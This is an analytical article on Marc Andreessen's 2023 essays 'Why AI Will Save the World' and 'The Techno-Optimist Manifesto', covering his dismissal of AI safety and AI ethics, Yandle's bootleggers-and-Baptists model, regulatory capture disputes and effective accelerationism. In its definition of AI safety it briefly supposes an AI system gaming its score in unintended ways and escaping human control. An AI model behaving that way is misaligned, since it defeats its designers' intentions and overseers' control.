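# Techno-Optimist Manifestos That Reject Both AI Doom and AI Ethics

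## The two essays and the dispute they entered

Techno-optimism is the belief that new technology does far more good than harm, and that societies should therefore want more of it, and sooner. Two essays by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen are among its best-known recent statements. *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared on 6 June 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October. In both, Andreessen rejects the fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, as well as most of the work that researchers and companies do on the harms AI already causes. This combination is a little surprising, because people who warn of a future catastrophe and people who study present harms have often been at odds, and an opponent of AI regulation would normally find it convenient to side with one group against the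 other.

Of the two essays, only the June one mentions "algorithmic bias", which Andreessen calls the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. The October manifesto does not name research on bias, but it lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

### Safety, ethics, and trust and safety

AI safety is research and policy work aimed mainly at preventing catastrophic or uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems. Its central technical problem is alignment, or making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A system that learns to maximise a score may find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted, and people in the field worry about a system much more capable than any human doing this. The worst possible outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future,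 are usually called existential risks.

AI ethics starts from systems already in use and studies bias, discrimination, labour, surveillance and accountability. Much of its evidence comes from testing real products. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis products on photographs of members of parliament. The products got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 35 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. This is an example of algorithmic bias, which means that a system's errors or decisions fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

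Trust and safety is a profession more than a research field. The term covers the teams and rules that online platforms use to handle abuse, fraud and harmful content. The teams include people who write policies on threats, moderators who review reported posts, and engineers who build software to catch fake accounts. When companies began selling chatbots, they needed similar rules for what a chatbot may write, and some of the vocabulary carried over.

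Andreessen uses "alignment" differently from the rest of the field. According to the June essay, people who think AI will kill everyone used the term "AI safety", and people who worry about harm to society use the newer term "AI alignment". But researchers who study catastrophic risk used "alignment" well before ChatGPT, although companies now also apply it to training chatbots not to produce offensive text.

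ChatGPT, released by OpenAI on 30 November 2022, brought all of this to a much larger public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals.

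Some ethics researchers thought these letters did damage. Their distraction argument was that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. Gebru and three of her co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of language models made this argument at the end of March 2023, in reply to the pause letter. They thought its signatories dwelt on the imagined powers of future machines and ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, filling the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, a news report on the October manifesto, describes the usual debate as one between people who wanted to pause or restrict AI and people who opposed limits on innovation. It places these researchers in a separate camp, many of them academics,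 who dismissed both sides as "AI hype" and urged work on bias, misinformation and economic dislocation.

The distraction argument assumes that headlines about extinction take attention away from discrimination, which Gebru and her co-authors did not try to measure. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability, and they disagreed with the safety researchers about which dangers the rules should address. They did not share the aim of people who use the distraction argument to call for fewer rules.

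### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen was an engineer before he became an investor. As a student he helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and he went on to co-found Netscape, which sold the browser's commercial successor. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded a16z, a venture capital firm. Such firms raise money from outside investors and buy stakes in young companies, most of which will return little, in the hope that a few become enormous. a16z made its name with early investments in companies like Skype, Facebook and Twitter (Fortune, 2026). The firm's profile, *Who We Are*, reports more than $100 billion under management as of 30 April 2026 and lists AI first among the sectors it invests in.

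The sums have grown considerably since the essays appeared. In January, Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that a16z had raised over $15 billion, by his count more than 18 per cent of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. He called AI and crypto "the key architectures of the future" and wrote that America would probably lose its technological lead if the firm failed to push national policy in the right direction. In August the firm raised another $1.1 billion for chips, memory, networking, data centres and robots, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* for the technology site The Next Web. The firm's stated policy is to take public political positions only on issues that bear directly on creating new companies, as AI regulation plainly does.

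Andreessen has also sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, since 2008, according to a profile at VectorShift. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, records that shareholders re-elected him on 27 May 2026 to serve until the next annual meeting. When he writes in the June essay that he had "a front row seat" at the fights over trust and safety, he is presumably referring, at least in part, to his position on Meta's board.

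Since June 2026 he has also had a formal government role as one of thirteen members of the Defense Policy Board. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, named him to the board, which advises the department's civilian leaders on strategy and the shape of the armed forces. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, noted that the appointment is legal, that a16z has invested billions in areas the board's advice may affect, and that Andreessen's disclosure stays sealed.

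This gives Andreessen a large stake in how heavily governments regulate AI, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong. Axios pointed out in 2023 that early investors like him stood to gain most from the technologies he promotes. The point is fair to raise against him in particular, because in the June essay he tells readers to discount warnings from people who are paid to study AI risk.

### *Why AI Will Save the World*

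The June essay came out exactly a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Andreessen later explained the timing on the Stratechery podcast, saying he believed that a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington and wanted to set people straight before it turned into law (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

The essay is about 7,000 words long and, though jeering in tone, is clearly organized. Andreessen first defines AI as mathematics and software, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He then argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about, from health to income to the resolution of conflicts, and that AI will extend human intelligence and so should improve those outcomes too. He attributes the fear of AI to moral panic, a contagious and exaggerated public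 fear that he says every important technology since electric lighting has set off. He grants that a panic can contain a legitimate concern and that new technologies have often had bad effects. After several paragraphs on the motives of people who call for regulation, he also grants that impugning motives is not enough and that he owes their arguments an answer on the merits.

Andreessen then lists five claimed risks: AI will kill everyone, ruin society with hateful or false output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He dismisses the first four as "not actually real" but accepts the fifth, which he thinks should be addressed with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He thinks the greatest danger is one he adds to the list, that China might win "global AI dominance" and its government would use AI to control its population and export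 the same system abroad.

The June essay puts AI safety's main worry first on its list and spreads the concerns of AI ethics over the next three items, in rather altered form. A reader who knew the ethics literature only from this essay would think it was mostly about offensive speech. Bias appears only in a parenthesis in a passage on speech rules. The essay covers whether there will be jobs, but not the conditions of people who label data or work under automated management. It presents surveillance as something the Chinese government does with AI, or something Western governments would have to do to stop people building it. It hardly mentions accountability for a system that makes a wrong decision about a loan or an arrest.

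The essay closes with a policy programme, which The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarised. Big AI companies and start-ups should build as aggressively as they can without government interference, and open-source AI, whose code anyone may copy and modify, should spread without barriers. Governments should work with the private sector to manage risks and to apply AI to the world's problems. The aim is for Western AI to prevail globally. The one restriction on the big companies is that the state must not let them achieve regulatory capture, that is, bend the rules to shut out competitors. This condition was pointed in June 2023, a few weeks after the head of the best-known AI company had asked the Senate to require licences. It also suits a firm that invests in the competitors, though the worry about capture is serious and many people with no investments share it.

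### *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*

The October manifesto has about 5,200 words in fifteen parts, the first two headed "Lies" and "Truth". It consists largely of one-sentence paragraphs that begin "We believe", a phrase Andreessen uses more than a hundred times. He mostly affirms his views, whereas in the June essay he states objections and answers them. In place of endnotes, he lists more than fifty "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", from Adam Smith to two pseudonymous accounts associated with effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible.

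Andreessen holds that everything good depends on economic growth, and that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. He argues that technology is the only source that can last, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of natural resources has sharp limits. He considers free markets the best way to produce technology and concludes that societies should deliberately speed up its development. AI is prominent in the essay, but most of what he writes about it is in one section, "Intelligence", where he calls it "a universal problem solver" and says any slowing of its development will lead to deaths. Much of the rest covers energy, prices, population and the character of the people who build things.

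Andreessen comes closest to discussing bias in the part on values, where he writes that technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion, national origin, gender" or various other things. The line expresses a familiar Silicon Valley ideal if it is about who may become a programmer, but it contradicts findings like those of Buolamwini and Gebru if it is about how AI systems treat people. Andreessen gives no sign of having that research in mind.

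The essays seem to be good evidence of the outlook at the top of a16z, and weaker evidence of what the firm will ask a legislature to do. The notice under the manifesto attributes the opinions in such posts to the individual author, not to a16z. But the June essay ends with a pledge that "my firm and I" will back the engineers who build AI, and the firm's profile quotes a sentence from the manifesto beneath its statement of company culture.

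### Reception and reissue

The first press reports on the June essay focused on different parts of it. For Fortune, Shin (2023) covered its promise of shared wealth, and Gordon (2023) its attack on content moderation. The manifesto drew more attention and more hostility. Fortune (2023) found it "less notable for its substance than for its style". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's claims that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy" and that its adherents are not utopians. Axios objected that Andreessen ignored or belittled the evidence of social and economic harm, and noted that he was due to appear on 24 October at an AI forum run by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Several technology executives praised the manifesto, including Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange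 Coinbase, on whose board Andreessen sits. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with most of its individual statements but not with accelerating AI in the face of existential risk.

Andreessen recorded a podcast on each essay soon after it appeared, the first with his partner Martin Casado and the second with Horowitz. a16z reissued both in January 2026. The manifesto conversation returned on New Year's Day as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and a Swedish podcast directory dates the reissue of *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) to 5 January. In the original June 2023 blurb for the latter, Andreessen and Casado promised to explain why the free market should decide AI's future; a16z's blurb for the reissue has "open markets rather than regulation" instead.

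The firm evidently still stands by the essays, and Andreessen mostly does too. In June 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) discussed his view that many common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. He has become more cautious about timing. He wrote in the manifesto that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff", but by April 2026, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thought that utopians and doomers alike were expecting change too quickly, given the "messy reality of 8 billion people".

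## How the essays describe their opponents

In the June essay, Andreessen sorts the people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" before discussing any of their warnings. The terms come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wanted to know why costly regulations so often have supporters in the industries that must obey them.

### Yandle's model

In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review rules that government agencies were proposing. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he had expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew it. The companies surprised him more, because some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

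He concluded that a company may want protection from its competitors more than it wants to be left alone. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. Regulators found the laws easy to administer.

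Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a lasting regulation needs both groups, since neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He also noted that bootleggers care mostly about the details. They like a ban on Sunday sales but would lose their trade under a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might well prefer. Their influence should therefore show in the text of a rule, which may set stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones, or require a particular technology where a limit on pollution would be enough.

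Yandle had real examples of this. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulphur coal, to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. In the early 1990s the timber company Weyerhaeuser sent biologists to look for northern spotted owl habitat outside its own timberland. Protecting the owl restricted the company's logging on 320,000 acres, but kept its competitors from logging more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's earnings for one quarter rose 81 per cent.

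These are good examples of regulation favouring established companies, but they don't show whether the owl needed the forest to be protected. The model explains why a rule passes and who profits from it, but the rule may be worth having even if someone profits.

### Andreessen's version

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) moves the example from Sunday closing to national Prohibition in the 1920s. The Baptists are now "true believers" in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source software. This was a fair reading of May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency while his company led the market. A licence is a barrier to entry, and a company that already employs lawyers and safety staff can meet its requirements most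 easily.

Andreessen extends this argument, writing that a cynic "would suggest" that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. One of the links he gives as evidence leads to a Stanford report on the progress and risks of AI. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay critically, objected that the researchers already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

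The extra step changes what "bootlegger" means, because Andreessen treats a grant to study a risk as if it were a share in the proceeds of a law. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law itself, which closes legal bars, whereas a professor draws the same salary whether or not Congress passes anything. A law that required audits would create work for auditors, and some safety researchers would presumably take it. That would give Andreessen's comparison some support, but he doesn't make that argument.

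Andreessen's evidence that bootleggers usually win is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", meaning their collapse would do so much damage that the government would have to rescue them. Andreessen says the big banks co-opted the law and are "much, much larger now" as a result.

The size of the large banks doesn't show capture by itself, because some of their growth came before the law. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia. To show capture, Andreessen would need the kind of evidence Yandle had for scrubbers, such as provisions that suited large banks and hurt small ones. He could perhaps have found some, since small banks complained about the cost of complying and few new banks opened in the following decade,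 although low interest rates also discouraged them. Prohibition is an awkward precedent for the claim that bootleggers win, since it lasted only thirteen years.

Andreessen promises to consider his opponents' arguments on their merits. But when he discusses the risk of human extinction, he says he will also question their motives, which he "would normally not do." Jacobs remarked that Andreessen had already been questioning their motives before that point.

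Andreessen suggests that some people who build AI and also warn about it are boasting. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen therefore advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". He treats a second group, the "AI safety expert", the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher", as one profession whose members "are paid to be doomers".

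Andreessen calls the belief in AI risk a cult. He writes that California has produced thousands of cults, from the self-improvement seminars of EST to the Manson Family, and that this one has wealthy donors, who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed crypto exchange. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The transformation becomes the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that could change the world become bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres. The airstrikes refer to a March 2023 article in Time magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Jacobs doesn't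 find any extinction scenario plausible, but he objected that Andreessen had treated one of the most extreme figures in the debate as typical, and that calling people a cult does not settle whether AI will kill people.

Andreessen's comparison of people worried about AI risk to a millenarian cult has some basis. A small community that expects the end of the world can go wrong in obvious ways, and he links to a first-person account of life in and around two Bay Area organisations in the field. But the comparison proves very little, because the definition of millenarianism he applies to them fits other beliefs equally well, including some of his own. In the same essay, he promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and imagines full automation as a spiral up to "a material utopia".

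In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded the sentences of fourteen texts by seven people who run or finance AI companies, looking for excessive trust in technology and at how the texts handle concerns about AI. One category, "Cult of Technology", covers quasi-religious confidence in technology's power. Each text's main score is the weighted count of sentences for the doctrine minus the count against, per thousand words. A separate balance score runs from 0 for a wholly one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. Both of Andreessen's essays came out as extreme cases of one-sided advocacy. That description seems right, but the main score is a poor guide to fairness because the scheme gives an attack on a critic the same weight as a reasoned counter-argument. An essay full of excellent rebuttals would also score high.

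### "The Enemy"

In the October manifesto, Andreessen gives his opponents a section of their own, "The Enemy", and says there that "our enemies are not bad people" but bad ideas. For six decades, he writes, a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology and life under various names, of which he gives twelve. Seven come from environmentalism or from debates about what companies owe the public:

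- "sustainability"
- "ESG", which stands for environmental, social and governance standards for companies
- "Sustainable Development Goals", a set of targets agreed at the United Nations
- "social responsibility"
- "stakeholder capitalism"
- "de-growth"
- "the limits of growth"

Andreessen also lists as enemies "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle", which in its strict form means holding back a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* presents the list as a list of AI's enemies. This is only partly right, because only "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" name the fields that deal with AI.

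Andreessen describes a six-decade campaign to demoralise society under twelve different names, but he doesn't say who runs it. He calls the ideas behind it "zombie ideas" and traces many of them to Communism. Modern environmentalism did begin about six decades before 2023, but the list also includes the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted only in 2015, and risk management, which banks and insurers practise without wishing to demoralise anyone. All twelve concepts, however, give somebody a reason to slow a company down.

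Andreessen ends the section by writing that people who hold these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*. Friedrich Nietzsche used the word for the grudge of people who are too weak to act and who turn their envy into a morality that condemns the strong. Andreessen uses it for a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives people mistaken values. He offers to help them out of what he calls their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

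Since June, he has stopped saying that individual researchers raise the alarm because somebody pays them, although he does accuse declining institutions of scrambling to justify their funding. He now describes most of his opponents as captives who sincerely believe what they say. This is kinder, but it still finds fault with the people, and the charge is harder to answer. A researcher accused of working for money can disclose her finances, but one accused of bitterness is likely to sound bitter when she denies it.

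Many readers did not accept the distinction between people and ideas. VentureBeat took the list to single out trust-and-safety and tech-ethics teams, and Axios counted people who work on stakeholder capitalism among the stated enemies. They had some reason to read it this way, since many companies have a department called "trust and safety" and an attack on the idea affects the people who work there. The section also names the "ivory tower" and its credentialed experts as an enemy, which Fortune (2023) thought would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the past couple of decades. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that without the list of enemies, Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself.

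One part of the June model survives intact. Andreessen also counts "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" among the enemies.

### What motives can show

Andreessen himself cautioned in June that impugning motives is not enough, and he was right. If a salaried researcher finds that a hiring program rejects more women than men, her salary has no bearing on whether it does, and someone else can repeat the test. Motives matter more when the public has to take a person's word. The May 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence with no argument. Its force came from the signatures, so it was reasonable to ask what the signatories stood to gain.

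The answer is uncomfortable for the heads of the big AI companies, but it is the opposite for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the same statement, because he had just quit his job at Google to speak freely about the risks. Andreessen links to a news report on Hinton's resignation when he describes the true believers.

By Andreessen's own definition, the test can't apply to him, because he reserves the word "bootlegger" for people who profit from "new restrictions, regulations, and laws", which excludes investors who profit from their absence. Yandle's version includes such investors. He wrote in 1983 that regulation is "relief for some and a burden for others", and that reform therefore has winners and losers too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another former government economist, applies the theory to deregulation and finds the pattern universal.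 On the deregulation side of the AI debate, the sincere party would be programmers who believe in open-source software and people who worry about free speech, and the bootleggers would be investors like a16z. The investors' interest doesn't make the programmers wrong, any more than Altman's interest in licences makes Hinton wrong.

The firm's financial interest is also mixed. Pérez-Urbina lists a16z among the venture capital firms that have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, so a cartel of big laboratories would benefit part of its portfolio. Nor could a reader have predicted what each investor would write from his investments alone. Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, who run two of the other firms on that list, each wrote a text that Pérez-Urbina found balanced, though both texts predate ChatGPT, which may explain some of their calm.

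### One movement or two

Andreessen puts safety experts and ethicists into one profession and says that work on social harm branched off from AI safety. The first claim is testable. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups of researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper with only safety keywords as "pure" safety, one with only ethics keywords as "pure" ethics, and the rest as mixed. Pure safety papers made up 44.6 per cent of the total, pure ethics papers 45.9 per cent, and mixed papers only 9.5 per cent.

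Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, joining each pair who had written together. They found that 83.1 per cent of the ties connected people within the same field, compared with roughly half if two groups of about this size mixed at random. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. This mostly reflects the general tendency of a few prolific authors to connect everybody, since the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field could reach each other in five steps, against an expected 21.5 per cent.

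The headline figure of 83.1 per cent seems to leave out mixed authors, whose papers matched keywords from both lists and who made up 51 per cent of repeat authors. Among pure safety authors, 73.5 per cent of ties stayed within the field, and among pure ethics authors, 68.2 per cent did. Combining these two figures gives exactly 83.1 if only ties between pure authors are counted. So the study shows two groups of specialists who seldom write together and a large group in between whose work touches both fields. Some people in that middle group may only have used a word from each list, and joint authorship does not measure other kinds of contact, such as reading and citing each other.

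This is enough to refute the idea that AI safety and AI ethics are a single profession. Roytburg and Miller also describe different origins for the two fields. Safety comes from philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom, and ethics comes from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. But Andreessen could still make the weaker claim that both groups want to restrict AI companies and so help each other politically, whether they mean to or not. The study doesn't address that claim, and in Yandle's model the Baptists and bootleggers didn't have to meet to help each other.

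### Regulatory capture in 2026

The model is still in use, for example in the debate over Anthropic's proposals in late 2026. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published by Axios, reported that he suggested Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that this was obvious "regulatory capture". He had already told CBS in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure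 their tech is safe*, 2026), much as Andreessen had written of a moral panic three years earlier.

Sacks's argument is about fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Sacks wrote that large laboratories can absorb such costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that businesses building many small custom models could not. The arithmetic is sound, and Yandle recommended looking for this sort of detail. How much it counts against Amodei depends on which models the law would cover. If the duties fell only on developers of the most capable models, as the word "frontier" suggests, a firm that adapts a small model to read invoices would pay nothing. VandeHei and Allen add that safety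 advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks's objection would apply to a law written to address that worry.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September for using product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime. Yandle would probably have approved, because he thought companies find it hard to build a cartel around the common law, where judges are unpredictable and the injured party sues after the event. But because liability provides a remedy after the harm, it is little use against extinction.

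In June 2023, Andreessen advised watching the actions of people who build AI and warn about it, and Amodei's actions are mixed. He wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which is a real setback in a race. But Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

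Karpf is as suspicious of Anthropic's motives as Sacks is, but concludes that the rules should be tougher. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and is willing to grant that the concern is genuine. But he doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. He objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, because bank supervisors can call on serious government penalties. Andreessen had used banks to argue that regulation ends up serving the companies it was meant to control.

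## Accelerationism and the claim that slowing AI is murder

Motives can't settle whether a danger is real, so Andreessen needs another reason to reject both AI safety and AI ethics. His reason is a theory of progress taken partly from economics and partly from an online movement. He calls it accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". According to this theory, anyone who slows technology does harm, whatever they are worried about. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares his October manifesto with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and from Gebru's DAIR institute. It finds that Andreessen regards both existential risk and tech ethics as "actively harmful to the techno-capital machine".

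### Growth, markets and the techno-capital machine

The theory starts from Andreessen's claim that technology will outlast population and natural resources as a source of economic growth. Economists measure technological progress as productivity, or how much people produce from the same inputs. Higher productivity makes goods cheaper and people richer. Andreessen lists problems he says technology has solved, including starvation with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric lighting and pandemics with vaccines. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, even one that technology caused.

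Most economists would accept much of this. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, James Pethokoukis defended the passage on productivity against a Gizmodo writer who called the manifesto a hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics. Productivity does explain most of the rise in living standards since the eighteenth century. But that gain is an average over many technologies, including leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades before governments banned it. We can't tell from the average whether a particular technology is safe to release this year.

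Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Nordhaus was measuring how companies and their customers divide the gains from higher productivity. He did not subtract costs that fall on other people, such as pollution, so the ratio can't show that a technology does more good than harm.

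Andreessen wants markets to direct technology because of an argument Friedrich Hayek made in a 1945 essay. Hayek pointed out that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, most of whom know only their own circumstances. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin economises without having to learn why. A planner could never collect all that knowledge in time. This is a good reason to doubt that a government agency could choose which AI models companies should build.

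Hayek's argument about prices is a weaker reason to leave AI companies alone, because a price reflects only the costs that the buyer or seller has to pay. A bank that buys software to score loan applications will soon find out if the software is slow. But it may never find out about the good customers the software rejected, who took no part in the sale. These people have the kind of local knowledge Hayek wrote about, and an audit for bias is one way to collect it. Extinction has no useful market price, since nobody would be left to collect on a bet. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* that banning poisonous substances or requiring precautions in their use is compatible with a competitive economy.

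*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that accelerationists want to manage a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. That is a little unfair to Andreessen, who also expects markets to pay for welfare programmes and basic research. But he doesn't explain how markets would deal with a harm that neither the buyer nor the seller bears.

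Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to the British philosopher Nick Land. In it, new technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so gives entrepreneurs a reason to develop more technology. Land described a similar loop in the 1990s but thought it was escaping human control, writing in his essay "Meltdown" that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Andreessen thinks the machine remains under human control and writes that "all the machines work for us". He gives no argument for this, although it is the point that AI safety researchers dispute.

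Andreessen also says he is not a utopian, because he shares what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision. Sowell argued in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) that political thinkers differ mainly in what they believe about human nature. People with a constrained vision think that everyone is somewhat selfish and knows rather little, so they distrust grand plans and expect trade-offs where others expect solutions. This fits Andreessen's view of central planners, but it fits badly with his belief that technology can solve every material problem and with a section of his manifesto called "Becoming Technological Supermen". The constrained vision also implies that the people who build AI are somewhat selfish and know rather little.

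In the same section, Andreessen paraphrases "a manifesto of a different time and place" without naming it. It is the *Manifesto of Futurism*, which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology, which matters because technology, unlike a violent poem, can injure people. Two points later, Marinetti glorified war as the world's only hygiene, and in 1919 he helped write the founding programme of Italian Fascism. Andreessen lists him among his patron saints. This doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, and the Futurists' excitement about cars and machines has appealed to people of all political views. But the sentence he paraphrases praises aggression for its own sake, and a reader who likes it will probably see caution as cowardice, even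 when it is justified.

### Effective accelerationism

The first two names on the list of patron saints are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc. The movement began in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon also runs a company, Extropic, that designs computer hardware on thermodynamic principles and had raised $14.1 million, according to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

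*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) also starts from thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that when an outside source of energy drives a collection of matter, as sunlight drives chemical reactions on Earth, the matter may tend to settle into forms that absorb and release energy well. Beff Jezos and bayeslord use this idea to explain life. In their account, intelligence helps living things find more energy, companies and states are larger organisms made up of people, and capitalism is "a form of intelligence" that directs resources to the most useful of these organisms. They conclude that the universe favours civilisations that use ever more energy, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

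Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a tendency in nature is not a duty. One reader illustrated this in a comment on the post by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. Thermodynamics is also a poor guide to speed. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite far too slowly for anyone to notice. The theory might predict where a process is heading, but accelerationists would still need a separate reason to want to get there sooner.

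Beff Jezos and bayeslord base an argument against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They infer that regulation slows progress by making companies and technologies more alike. Andreessen similarly writes that he believes in "embracing variance". But natural selection improves a population because the failures die and the others carry on. If one failure could kill everyone, more variance would also mean more chances of that happening.

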